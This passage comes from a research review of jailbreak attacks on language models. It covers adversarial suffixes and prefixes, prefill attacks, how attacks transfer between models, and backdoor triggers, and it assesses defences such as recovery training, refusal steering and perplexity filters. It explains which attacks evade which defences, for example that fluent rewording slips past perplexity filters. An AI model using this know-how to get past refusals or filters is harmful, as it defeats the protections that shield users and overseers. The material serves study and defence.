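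The two papers agree on suffixes despite these differences. The prefix measurements show that an attack can succeed without high attention from the answer's tokens in later layers. They don't refute the dominance account, because nobody has yet shown that prefixes have low dominance scores.

A suffix can't change the vectors of the request before it, so it has to draw the template tokens' attention away from the request. Prefixes probably work differently, because the request's tokens can attend to a prefix from the first layer onwards, and this can change their vectors. Later tokens can then pick up the prefix's influence even if they attend almost entirely to the request.

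For example, in the prompt "This is for a class of ten-year-olds. Name three rivers in France.", the tokens of "Name three rivers" can take in information about the ten-year-olds. A template token that attends only to "Name three rivers" then receives some of that information. An attention measurement would attribute everything the template token receives to the request. So would the dominance score, because it counts contributions by the token they come from, not by where the information originated.

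Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the answer's tokens, but the indirect route depends on attention from the request's tokens, so the high attention to prefixes in early layers doesn't directly support this explanation. They also reported these measurements only for successful attacks, so the results can't show whether successful prefixes differ from failed ones.

Cutting connections inside the model would show more clearly than further attention measurements whether prefixes work the same way as suffixes. An experimenter could block the flow of information from the prefix to the request in one run, and from the prefix to the template tokens in another. If only the first cut stopped the attacks, prefixes would be working through the request, and the explanation for suffixes would not apply to them. If the second cut weakened the attacks as much as it does with suffixes, the same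 mechanism would explain both, and the attention averages would have been misleading. Both cuts are possible on the models that Eddoubi and colleagues used.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and later sets off with a trigger phrase. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) explains that sinks form near the start of the text, so triggers placed as prefixes line up with them and concentrate attention. Triggers in the middle or at the end don't line up and fail. With backdoors, then, sinks help prefixes and not suffixes, which is the opposite of what the work on GCG would suggest.

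The two results can both be right, because an attacker who installs a backdoor changes the model's weights and can train it to use its existing sinks, while GCG changes only the prompt. A GCG prefix also comes after the start-of-text marker and the template's opening tokens, which probably already serve as sinks, so placing it near the start may help little.

State-space models have no attention, and instead pass information forward in a running summary of the text so far. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* searches for adversarial suffixes on one such model. If a suffix stops the model from refusing, it must do so by changing that summary. An explanation that covers every architecture, and both prefixes and suffixes, would therefore have to describe how added text changes the refusal decision. Dominating the template tokens would be the way GCG suffixes do this in transformers,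 and the evidence for that is good in the small models Ben-Tov and colleagues tested. Prefixes seem more likely to act indirectly, through the request, but this remains a guess until someone tests it by cutting the relevant attention connections.

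## Does text found on one model work on another?

GCG can search only on a model whose internals are open. The text it finds matters much more if it also works on models that weren't used in the search. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how common this is, and they call it transfer. Papers often use "universal" both for transfer and for success on many requests, but a suffix can have either property without the other.

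### The claim of 2023

Zou and colleagues tested transfer with three suffixes. Two came from searches on Vicuna 7B and 13B together, and the third came from a search that added two Guanaco models. All three searches used the same 25 requests. On 388 new requests, success rates were close to 100% on several open-weight models not used in the searches, and Zou and colleagues called transfer "pervasive" across the models they studied.

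These rates favour the suffixes in several ways. For each open-weight model, Zou and colleagues reported whichever of the three suffixes did best on it. On Pythia 12B, a plain instruction to open with an agreeable phrase did about as well, so the result there doesn't depend on machine-found text. They also reported rates that counted a request as a success if any suffix worked. On the commercial model GPT-3.5, this rate was 86.6%, compared with 47.4% for the best of the three suffixes alone.

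An early result also suggested that a suffix can fit its source models so closely that it works less well on others. During the search on four models, the success rate on commercial models rose in the first half and then began to fall, while the loss on the source models levelled off.

### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated these searches and tried the results on 13 open-weight chat models. Their measure was the gain from adding the suffix:

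gain = max(0, success rate with the suffix − success rate without it)

The subtraction matters because some models answer harmful requests even without a suffix. MPT-7B-Chat did so for 12% of the requests in one test set. Meade and colleagues made three suffixes for each source and averaged the gains. Setting negative gains to zero can inflate that average. For example, changes of +12, −8 and −4 points average 0, but they average 4 if the two negative changes are counted as zero.

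It also makes an average of exactly zero more informative, since none of the three suffixes can then have raised the success rate. The average was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling 7B β. Each average covers three suffixes and 25 requests, or 75 attempts. If those attempts were independent, a true success rate of 4% would still produce 75 failures about one time in twenty, so a small effect remains possible. Meade and colleagues also judged only the first 64 tokens of a single answer to each prompt, so they would have missed an answer that turned harmful later or a success on a second try.

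Some suffixes did transfer to other models. Those from two of the three sources affected MPT-7B-Chat, and those found using only Vicuna models affected Guanaco 7B.

Searching on the resistant models themselves didn't produce text that transferred consistently. Suffixes found on Llama 2 7B Chat failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa, although the two models belong to the same family. But suffixes found on the 13-billion version gained only 4 points on average even on that model, so they had little effect to transfer, and part of this result reflects failed searches.

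Meade and colleagues reproduced some of the 2023 results, including the success on GPT-3.5, and they don't deny that transferable suffixes exist. They object that GCG isn't reliable, which would require most searches to produce a good suffix, and that its suffixes don't transfer consistently, which would require a suffix to work on most other models.

### Preference optimisation and fine-tuning

All three models with zero gains had undergone preference optimisation, a kind of training that uses comparisons between answers to make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. Six of the 13 models had this training (two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families). The other seven had only been fine-tuned to imitate example answers.

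To study the difference, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned three models from the Llama 2 7B base, including one trained to imitate the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat. Without a suffix, the imitator gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of requests across five test sets, compared with 0% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 1.0% for Starling 7B β. By that measure, it seemed about as safe as those two models, which were trained with preference optimisation. But GCG found effective suffixes for all three fine-tuned models within the first few steps, while its searches on Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling 7B β were slower and much less successful.

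This is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse plain requests without learning to resist text found by search. It is weaker evidence that preference optimisation provides the resistance, because the models also differed in other ways.

The models received different system messages. Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat received a long one asking for safe and ethical answers, Vicuna and Guanaco received a short one about being helpful, and Gemma received none. Arditi and colleagues found that Llama 2's default system prompt prevented many harmful answers even after they had removed the refusal direction, so the system message could explain some of the resistance to transfer. OpenChat, the only one of the seven fine-tuned models to receive the long message, resisted transfer despite having no preference optimisation.

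The Llama 2 message can't be the whole explanation, though. Gemma resisted attacks without it, and the three models Meade and colleagues trained had it and were still easy to attack.

Starling's developers made it by adding preference optimisation to OpenChat. Text found on other models transferred poorly to both, which suggests that in this family the resistance didn't depend on the extra training.

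The searches also had a 24-hour limit. Many of those on preference-optimised models had not produced any harmful answers by then, so longer searches might have done better. When Meade and colleagues reran part of the 2023 experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat, their three suffixes gave widely different results, and three searches are too few to estimate a typical result.

The best comparison is between Llama 2 7B Chat and its imitator, because they share a base model, a chat template and a system message. They still differ in the amount of safety training and the data used for it. A direct test would be to train two copies of one base model on the same requests for the same number of steps, one with preference optimisation and the other with imitation.

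### Suffixes that transferred further

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) reported much more transfer in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*. They used ordinary GCG to make one suffix for each of 50 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on all 50 requests and on five open-weight models. The highest transfer rate to Mistral v0.2 was 22% when each request kept its own suffix, and 82% when the single best suffix was used for every request. The same change raised the rate for Vicuna from 50% to 94%, while transfer to Llama 2 and Llama 3 stayed fairly low.

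Picking the best of 50 suffixes always inflates the measured success rate, but not by this much. If all 50 had a true success rate of 20%, the best measured rate on 50 requests would be about 33% by chance. Some suffixes must therefore be better than others, and repeated searches from different random starts confirmed that their strength varies a lot.

Huang, Shah and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of suffixes have this wide effect. If that also held for the searches by Meade and colleagues, three suffixes would include a strong one at most 27% of the time. The average over three suffixes could then be close to zero even though fifty searches would find one that transfers.

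In the second experiment, the search still favored suffixes that made an answer likely, but it now also favored those that lowered the refusal signal inside the source model, Llama 3. Each request again had its own suffix.

| Goal of the search | Llama 3 (source) | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG | 2% | 0% | 12% | 44% | 8% |
| Answer likely and refusal signal low | 58% | 8% | 82% | 90% | 90% |

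This comparison is cleaner than the first because both rows use the same requests, source model and judge, and neither is limited to the best suffix. It suggests that text that lowers the refusal signal in one model often weakens refusal in others too. However, the ordinary suffixes worked on only 2% of requests on Llama 3 and 44% on Mistral v0.1. When an attack fails on its source model but succeeds on another, much of its success probably comes from the target model. Rates for unmodified requests and for random text would show how much of the 90% on Mistral comes from the suffix.

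The two papers differ in most of the choices that affect a transfer rate:

| | Meade and colleagues | Huang, Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of the search | An agreeable opening | An answer, plus a low refusal signal |
| Models used in each search | One to four | One |
| Requests used in each search | 25 | One |
| Suffixes from each source | 3 | 50 |
| Main figure | Average gain over no suffix | Success rate, often for the best suffix |
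| Open-weight models tested | 13 | Five in the main comparison |
| Judge | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 |

The difference in judges is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Both judges are safety classifiers from the same series, though Huang, Shah and colleagues used a different classifier for a second set of requests. They report that their judge from this series tended to miss harmful answers written in code or in foreign languages, which would lower their rates. The goal of the search and the choice of the best suffix probably matter far more.

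The two papers' results for Llama 2 are similar. Meade and colleagues saw almost no transfer to its 7-billion-parameter chat version. Huang, Shah and colleagues found fairly low transfer even for the best of 50 ordinary GCG suffixes, and suffixes made with the revised goal succeeded on only 8% of requests. Meade and colleagues were right that transfer from ordinary GCG is unreliable, but that isn't true of every suffix or search method.

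### A matrix of five models

In their comparison of prefixes and suffixes, Eddoubi and colleagues tested text found on each of five models on all five. In the table below, each row is the model used to find the text, and each column is the model that received it. Each cell gives the percentage of 100 requests that succeeded, first with text found as a prefix and then with text found as a suffix. A request counted as a success if the text worked when placed either before or after it. Bold marks results where the text was found and tested on the same model.

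| Found on | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | **15 / 12** | 1 / 0 | 37 / 39 | 1 / 0 | 60 / 61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 / 27 | **61 / 46** | 56 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 52 / 52 |
| Mistral 7B | 12 / 13 | 1 / 1 | **80 / 94** | 0 / 0 | 61 / 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 / 25 | 1 / 5 | 43 / 59 | **36 / 41** | 61 / 73 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14 / 12 | 1 / 1 | 31 / 44 | 0 / 0 | **99 / 97** |

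Whether text transfers depends far more on the target model than on the source model. Text found on other models succeeded on 0% to 1% of requests on Llama 2 and 0% to 5% on Qwen2.5, but on 52% to 73% on Vicuna. Tests on a single target model can therefore make transfer look common or almost nonexistent, depending on the model chosen.

A model can also resist text found on other models and still be vulnerable to text found by searching on it directly. Text found on Qwen2.5 worked on that model for about half of the requests or more, but text found on other models almost never did. The reverse happened with DeepSeek 7B, where text found on Qwen2.5 worked about twice as often as text found on DeepSeek itself. The searches on DeepSeek evidently missed text that would have worked, which partly explains the low success rate of the text they found.

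On Vicuna, suffixes found on other models succeeded for only 15% to 25% of requests when placed after the request, as they were during the search. When they could also be placed before the request, they succeeded for 52% to 73%. Prefixes found on other models, which stayed before the request, succeeded for 48% to 54%. So text from other models worked for roughly half of the requests when placed first, whichever model it came from. These results count against the earlier suggestion that Vicuna complies when almost any text follows the request, and raise the possibility that almost any text before the request would work.

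Eddoubi and colleagues give no rate for random text or unmodified requests. Meade and colleagues found that the same version of Vicuna answered only 8% of a similar set of requests harmfully with nothing added. Vicuna therefore probably wouldn't reach a rate near 50% on unmodified requests, but it might with random text added. If it did, the Vicuna column would measure how easily any added text disrupts that model's refusals, and would be weak evidence about whether searched text transfers.

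All five models are small and none is newer than 2024, so the matrix doesn't show how text transfers between the open-weight models of 2026. Struppek and colleagues compared 50 models, including recent large ones, but they tested prefills.

Huang, Shah and colleagues tested a slightly later model, deepseek-reasoner. This is DeepSeek's name for its hosted reasoning model, which was presumably the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 of January 2025. One text found with Llama 3 succeeded on 90% of 50 new requests to it. The search for that text started from a hand-written jailbreak, so the result isn't evidence about GCG suffixes alone. The result also lacks a comparison with unmodified requests, which matters because Struppek and colleagues report that the model often gives harmful answers when asked repeatedly.

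### Do similar models share weaknesses?

Zou and colleagues suggested that their suffixes worked well on GPT models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, tests a general version of this idea on 20 open-weight models and 33 kinds of jailbreak. This gives 20 × 19 = 380 pairs of models, counting transfer from A to B separately from B to A.

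The paper compares the vectors that two models compute for the same harmless prompts. These vectors may have different lengths and store the same information in different places, so measures of this kind usually compare relations between prompts rather than individual numbers. Suppose the two prompts closest to "Name three rivers in France" are a question about European rivers and a question about Paris in one model, but the same river question and a question about lakes in the other. The models share one of the two neighbours, so the score for that prompt is 0.5. Averaging over many prompts gives a score for the pair of models.

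Two things went with more transfer: higher similarity between the models and a stronger effect of the jailbreak on its source. To measure transfer, the paper keeps only the prompts that score at least τ on the source model and averages their success on the target:

transfer = mean success on the target, over prompts with source strength ≥ τ

For example, three prompts might score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 on the source model and succeed at rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 on the target model. A threshold τ of 0.5 drops the third prompt, so the transfer rate is the average of 0.6 and 0.4, which is 0.5.

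Jailbreaks that assign the model a persona transferred far more often than those written in a cipher. The paper takes this as support for its account, in which ordinary language draws on representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models. A simpler explanation for some of the difference is that a target model that can't decode the cipher can't answer the request. GPT-3.5 Turbo was similarly protected from Base64 jailbreaks because it decoded Base64 poorly.

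A correlation across pairs could also come from shared training data or similar safety training. The paper therefore changed the similarity directly in three pairs of models, by training a student on a teacher's answers to harmless requests and on the student's own refusals of harmful ones. Similarity rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, with a Gemma 2 teacher and a Qwen2.5 14B student. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. These are large changes, since pairs without this training rarely scored above 0.5.

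Transfer from student to teacher then rose in all three pairs, at every value of τ. One test used a fixed list of jailbreaks. Neither the list nor the teacher had changed, so the rise must come from a change in which jailbreaks counted as strong on the student, whose weaknesses now predicted the teacher's better. A second test, closer to this report's subject, used GCG to find new suffixes. Suffixes found on the trained students worked on the teachers more often than those found on the original students.

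This is good evidence that imitating a model's harmless answers can make two models share weaknesses. It is weaker evidence that similar representations are the cause, because the training also made the student word its answers more like the teacher's, and suffixes may transfer for that reason. Transfer and similarity also didn't rise closely together during training, which the paper attributes to measuring similarity at a single layer. A useful control would be to train the student on a third model's answers and check whether transfer to the original teacher still rises.

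The target model's own resistance must also matter, because similarity and strength can't explain everything in Eddoubi and colleagues' matrix. Its Vicuna model and Llama 2 7B Chat come from the same Llama 2 base. Suffixes found on Llama 2 7B Chat succeeded on 73% of requests to Vicuna, but those found on Vicuna succeeded on none of the requests to the Llama model. Similarity doesn't explain this difference, because it is normally the same in both directions. Strength would predict the opposite, since Vicuna's suffixes were much stronger on the model they were found on (97%) than the Llama model's were on theirs (41%).

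That resistance might come from a stronger refusal signal. Ball and colleagues found that a suffix's success on new requests correlates strongly with properties including how much the request activates the refusal direction without the suffix. Suppose two models both refuse when the signal is above 2, and a suffix lowers it by 4 in each. If a request starts at 5 in one model and at 8 in the other, the suffix works only on the first. Two models could therefore share a weakness but not be vulnerable to the same suffix, though nobody has yet shown that this explains the gap between Vicuna and Llama 2.

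Models fine-tuned from the same chat model should have more in common than models fine-tuned from the same base model. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B Chat. It trained a simple classifier on the original model's activations to predict which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned version not used to train the classifier. Accuracy was higher with activations from deeper layers and settled at around 75% or higher from about the fifteenth layer. How good that is depends on how often the jailbreaks worked, because if 75% of them failed, always predicting failure would do equally well.

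Two models that behave identically can still have different weaknesses. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves this for a simple case in which two networks give the same output for every input but represent the input differently inside. For example, one network might store a request as (3, 4), while the other stores it as (4, 3) and swaps the numbers back before answering. Any added text has the same effect on both. But adding the vector (1, 0) to the stored numbers makes the first network answer as if the request were (4, 4) and the second as if it were (3, 5). In the paper's experiments on language models, attacks on internal representations worked on the model they were made for but did not transfer to others. Text reaches every model in the same form, so a text suffix has a chance of transferring that a trained vector usually lacks.

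## Do defences confirm the explanations?

If an explanation of added text's effect is right, removing the cause it names should weaken that effect, so a defence that removes the cause also tests the explanation. For example, when Ben-Tov and colleagues suppressed a suffix's influence on the template tokens, most attacks failed. But a defence can also work for reasons its designers didn't intend, so its results on attacks it wasn't built for are often the most informative.

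### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues argued that models continue harmful answers because training never shows them how to stop partway. To test this, they wrote training examples that each contain a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. For a model that should decline to write limericks, the response might read "There once was a cat from I can't write limericks."

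In half of the examples k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. The loss covered only the refusal, so the model didn't learn to write the harmful opening:

L = −ln P(refusal | request, first k tokens of the harmful answer)

They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 such examples, mixed with harmless requests that the original model had answered. The table shows attack success before and after this recovery training.

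| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, same set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, requests from the GCG paper | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, same set of requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, another set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The drop for prefills shows that a model can learn to recover, but is weak evidence about why the model was vulnerable, because it was trained on almost exactly that situation. The drop for varied sampling is better evidence for shallow alignment. That attack adds no text and relies on the model occasionally missing its usual refusal opening. If harmful answers get through because the model misses that opening, learning to recover later should produce this drop.

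The GCG results fit the explanation less well. If a suffix worked only by producing an agreeable opening, a model that recovers from nearly all prefills should also recover from nearly all suffixes. But on one set of requests, GCG still succeeded about half as often as before. This agrees with Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that a suffix does more than supply the opening.

Fang and colleagues used the same recipe on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The success rate of ten-token prefills fell from 81.5% to 0.6%, and that of forty-token prefills fell from 68.5% to 0.6%, so the result for prefills isn't specific to Llama 2.

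It is less clear how much recovery training impairs harmless use. When Qi and colleagues compared their model's answers with an older OpenAI model's, their model's win rate fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* retested recovery training on five models and ran a new GCG search on every trained model. It also asked the models 50 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process.

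| Model | GCG success, before → after | Harmless look-alikes answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.0% → 3.5% | 72% → 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.5% → 8.5% | 98% → 26% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 59.5% → 8.0% | 98% → 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.0% → 23.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.0% → 43.0% | 94% → 98% |

Recovery training reduced GCG's success by at least half on three of the five models, the same three that began refusing most of the harmless look-alikes. Some of the protection against suffixes may therefore come from models refusing anything suspicious more readily, rather than from deeper alignment, though five models are too few to be sure.

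### Protecting only the first five tokens

Qi and colleagues also tested the shallow account by trying to preserve refusals. If refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of the answer, protecting those tokens should be enough. Further training on 100 harmful examples normally destroys a chat model's refusals, so they repeated that training with a strong penalty for changing the model's predictions at the first five tokens and only a weak one afterwards.

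On Llama 2 7B Chat, training on the harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9% without the penalty, but only to 4.6% with it. On Gemma 7B, the share after training was 81.6% without the penalty and 1.9% with it. The models were also trained to answer harmfully when a request contained a trigger phrase. The trigger then produced harmful answers to 90.9% of requests to Llama 2 without the penalty and 10.9% with it.

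This result supports shallow alignment more strongly than the prefill results do, because the penalty affected little besides how the opening could change. It shows that keeping the opening intact is nearly enough for a model to refuse ordinary requests. The tests used no prefills, so they don't show whether the later tokens had become more harmful.

### Treating every position as the start of the answer

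Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, studied training that makes a model behave the same way with and without some added text. For prefills, they ran the original model on the bare request and recorded p, its probabilities for the first token of the answer. They then ran the model being trained on the same request with a harmful prefill, and recorded its next-token probabilities qₜ at each of k positions along the prefill. The loss is the average gap between the two:

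L = (1/k) Σₜ D(p, qₜ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the original model opens with a refusal 98% of the time, the training pushes it to give those refusal words a 98% probability at every point in the prefill. This extends the tendency to refuse at the start of a reply to the whole prefill. A small amount of training on ordinary refusals keeps the two sets of probabilities from drifting towards compliance together.

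The experimenters trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B on 23 prefills per harmful request and tested them on 50 new requests with prefills. Before training, adding a prefill raised the compliance rate by 52 percentage points on Llama and 36 on Gemma. After training, the increase was 0 on both models.

A difference of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the model refused, because a model that complies with 60% of harmful requests both with and without a prefill also scores zero. Even if neither model complied with any of the 50 prefilled requests, a model with a true compliance rate of 6% would comply with none of 50 requests about one time in twenty.

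The paper also tests methods that match the model's internal states instead of its output, by comparing activations or attention at the request's tokens. This can't work for prefills, because they don't affect those tokens and the difference is therefore zero before training begins. One of these methods left Llama at 50%, and another at 46%.

On Gemma, however, the activation method raised the measure from 36% to 80%, even though its objective gave the model nothing useful to learn about prefills. Further training can evidently change this measure a lot for other reasons. Still, the one objective that acts where the prefill does reduced the measure to zero on both models, a much more consistent result than the activation method's.

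After this training, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only slightly, from 0.594 to 0.586. But MMLU doesn't test whether the model still continues a harmless prefill. A developer who supplies the first bracket of a JSON record needs the model to carry on from it, and this training teaches the model to start again after a prefill. Gautam and colleagues trained it to do so only on harmful requests, so it may have learned to restart only on those, but this would need to be tested.

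### Raising the refusal signal during the answer

Yang and colleagues found that a prefill gradually weakens a model's refusal signal while leaving more of its harm signal intact. Their defence, J-Anchor, is based on that finding and doesn't require retraining the model. It measures both signals just before the answer, where a prefill can't affect them, and uses them to set a target for the refusal signal after that point.

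J-Anchor expresses each signal in standard deviations above its average on 500 harmless requests. It leaves the model alone unless the signals before the answer are high enough. For the remaining requests, it sets

target = ρ × max(refusal signal before the answer, harm signal before the answer)

where ρ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. Suppose the refusal signal starts at 1, the harm signal at 2, and ρ is 3, which gives a target of 6. If the refusal signal has sunk to 0.5 by the tenth token of the prefill, J-Anchor adds about 5.5 along the refusal direction. While the model writes its own words, J-Anchor intervenes only if the signal drops below its starting value of 1. (The real method applies this separately to several refusal directions in many layers.)

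The table gives success rates on 313 harmful requests, first with a short fixed prefill, then with 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The control used the same rule but pushed the activations in random directions.

| Model | No defence | Random directions | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% / 90.4% | 49.5% / 80.5% | 1.0% / 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% / 92.3% | 0.3% / 0.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
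| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.3% / 91.7% | 45.4% / 59.1% | 0.3% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.7% / 90.7% | 34.5% / 53.0% | 3.8% / 11.5% |

On Llama and the two Qwen models, the choice of direction clearly mattered. On Gemma 4, random directions did almost as well, so that result does not support the claim that refusal-related directions are special. Large random changes may stop the model from writing coherently, and the judge counts an incoherent answer as a failed attack.

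J-Anchor's target is at least two or three times the original refusal signal, so the results also don't show that restoring the signal to its original level is enough. Adding enough of a refusal direction can make a model refuse even a question about yoga, so the defence could work whatever caused the model to stop refusing. The very low attack success rates are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that a prefill works by eroding the signal.

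J-Anchor impaired harmless use only modestly because it mostly leaves harmless requests alone. Refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones stayed at 7.6% on Llama and rose from 12.0% to 16.0% on Gemma. On a second set of such requests, the largest increase was on Qwen3.5, from 11.7% to 17.0%. These refusal tests used no prefills either. Accuracy on two sets of 100 mathematics problems, as graded by a language model, rose or fell by at most three points.

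### Refusal that survives the loss of one signal

*Fail-Closed Alignment* addresses a different weakness, which is that erasing one direction can make many models stop refusing. Its training method tries to give models several independent ways to refuse. The name comes from engineering, where a fail-closed system stops when a part breaks instead of continuing without protection.

Each round of training has three steps:

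1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Erase that direction, and all those from earlier rounds, while the model processes harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, and to keep answering harmless requests as the original did.

Erasing several directions works like erasing one. If the columns of Q are unit vectors at right angles to each other that span the chosen directions, an activation x becomes

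x′ = x − QQᵀx.

After ten rounds, the experimenters erased all ten directions from the trained Llama 3 8B. Harmful answers rose only from 0% to 1%. In a control version, each round erased only the newest direction, so the model could keep relying on the older ones. Erasing all ten from the control model raised harmful answers to 97%. The training therefore worked as designed, at least on this model.

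The training also protected all five models from suffixes. New GCG searches on the trained models succeeded on 1.0% to 3.0% of requests, compared with 17.5% to 59.5% before training. For Granite 4.1 8B, a newer model, the success rate on 50 requests fell from 70% to 10%.

The paper's comparison with latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand harmful changes to its activations, complicates the idea that suffixes worked because refusal depended on one direction. GCG succeeded on only 4.5% of requests against a Llama 3 8B trained this way, but erasing a single direction still produced harmful answers 51.5% of the time. On Gemma 2 2B the figures were 3.5% and 56.5%. A model can evidently depend heavily on one direction and still resist suffixes, perhaps because the suffixes can't weaken that direction enough.

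Recovery training is meant to deepen refusal, but it also made refusal much less dependent on one direction. With a direction erased, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 63.5% or 66.5% of requests before the training, depending on how the experimenters found the direction, and to at most 6.5% afterwards. Each kind of training reduces both weaknesses, so we can't tell from the success of either kind which weakness mattered more.

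A smaller experiment in the paper tests the refusal signal more directly. Recovery training had left Gemma 2 9B open to FlipAttack, which reorders the words of a request and adds instructions for reading them. The attack succeeded 82% of the time and reduced the refusal signal by 96.4%. Restoring the signal cut the success rate to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. This is good evidence that losing the signal contributes to the attack's success. Restoring the signal on harmless requests would show whether the model starts refusing those too.

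The training also made some models answer fewer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The share answered fell from 72% to 46% on Llama 2 and from 100% to 76% on Gemma 2 9B. Of the other three original models, two showed drops of 10 points or less and one showed a slight rise. These rates may overstate how well the method preserves answers to harmless requests, because its training included 200 other requests from the same collection.

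### The fifth of prefills that still worked

Fail-closed training included no examples of answers that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal, but it still lowered the average success rate of prefill attacks from 49.6% to 21.7%. The tests covered five models and used prefills of 5 to 25 tokens that agreed to help and named the request.

Most of the remaining fifth comes from one model, the trained Llama 3 8B, on which success ranged from 83.5% to 87.5% depending on the length. If its average is 85.5%, it contributes about 17 of the 21.7 points, and the other four models average about 6%.

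Llama 3 8B was also the model that the training had best protected against attacks in the prompt, which succeeded 0.5% of the time on average. It kept refusing with ten directions erased, yet prefilling an agreeable opening made it comply almost every time. So for this model, a lack of independent refusal signals can't be the main reason prefills work. The shallow account explains the result better, because the training gave the model many ways to start a refusal but never taught it to refuse after starting an answer.

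That explanation doesn't account for the two Gemma models and Qwen2.5 14B, which had the same training and ended at 5.5% or lower. In those models, the new ways of refusing apparently still worked after the answer had begun. Finding out why would probably require tracking each refusal direction along a prefill in both Llama 3 and one of these three models.

### Filtering out text that looks unnatural

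The defences of 2023 mostly targeted something easier to see: GCG suffixes look like gibberish. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, proposed to catch them by measuring how predictable a prompt is. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)).

If every token in a prompt has a probability of 0.1 given those before it, the perplexity is 10. Suppose "Name three rivers in France." has eight such tokens, and a gibberish suffix adds 20 more, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is then about 1,390. With a fluent suffix of the same length, whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would stay at 10. A filter with a cutoff of 500 would block the prompt with the gibberish suffix but allow the one with the fluent suffix.

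Averaging perplexity over a long prompt can hide a short piece of gibberish. With 400 ordinary tokens added to the same example, the perplexity would be only about 14, so a filter has to score short stretches separately to catch the gibberish. Moving the gibberish from the end to the beginning should make little difference, unless the filter checks only the end.

Another defence, *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and goes by what most of the answers do. "Nbme three rivxrs in France" is still easy to understand, but a suffix that depends on exact tokens may stop working. Suppose a suffix needs five tokens of five characters each, and each character has a 10% chance of changing. All five tokens survive in a given copy with probability 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. They survive in at least five of nine copies only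 about 0.02% of the time.

Random changes protect a model only because of the majority vote. Best-of-N jailbreaking makes similar changes to a harmful request and succeeds if the model complies with any version. *Fail-Closed Alignment* found that trying up to 7,200 versions of a request succeeded 98% of the time against the original Llama 2 7B.

Both defences test whether successful attacks must look strange or depend on exact wording. Fang and colleagues included a perplexity filter in their comparison, which shows how well fluent text evades it. AutoDAN recombines hand-written jailbreaks, and PAIR has one language model reword a request until another answers it. The table gives the attacks' success rates without and with the filter.

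| Attack | Kind of text | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Mostly gibberish | 7% → 8% | 42% → 33% |
| AutoDAN | Fluent | 17% → 9% | 28% → 23% |
| PAIR | Fluent | 9% → 8% | 70% → 70% |

The filter did nothing against PAIR on Qwen2.5, so text doesn't need to be unnatural to weaken refusal. More surprisingly, it also did poorly against GCG, probably because the cutoff was too high to catch most of the suffixes. That result is specific to this cutoff and doesn't show that GCG suffixes are hard to detect. Even at this cutoff, the filter lowered Llama's score on a harmless test of writing database queries from 0.970 to 0.911, presumably because code and table names can look as improbable as an attack.

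A filter also can't show that the strangeness of a text causes an attack to work, because it blocks the text without changing what it would have done. Randomly changing characters comes closer to testing the cause. If this stops a gibberish suffix but not a fluent instruction, the suffix depended on its exact form, as most suffixes did in Liu and colleagues' tests on Jev.

### Attackers who adapt

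Most tests of a defence use attacks prepared before the defence existed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) argues that this makes defences look much stronger than they are, because a real attacker can study the defence and search for an attack that gets past it.

This objection matters more for security than for explanation. If a suffix works by lowering the refusal signal, keeping the signal from falling should stop that suffix from working, and a fixed attack is the right way to test this. If an attack adapted to the defence later succeeds in a different way, the explanation may still be right about the original suffix. It would be wrong only as an account of every way that added text can weaken refusal.

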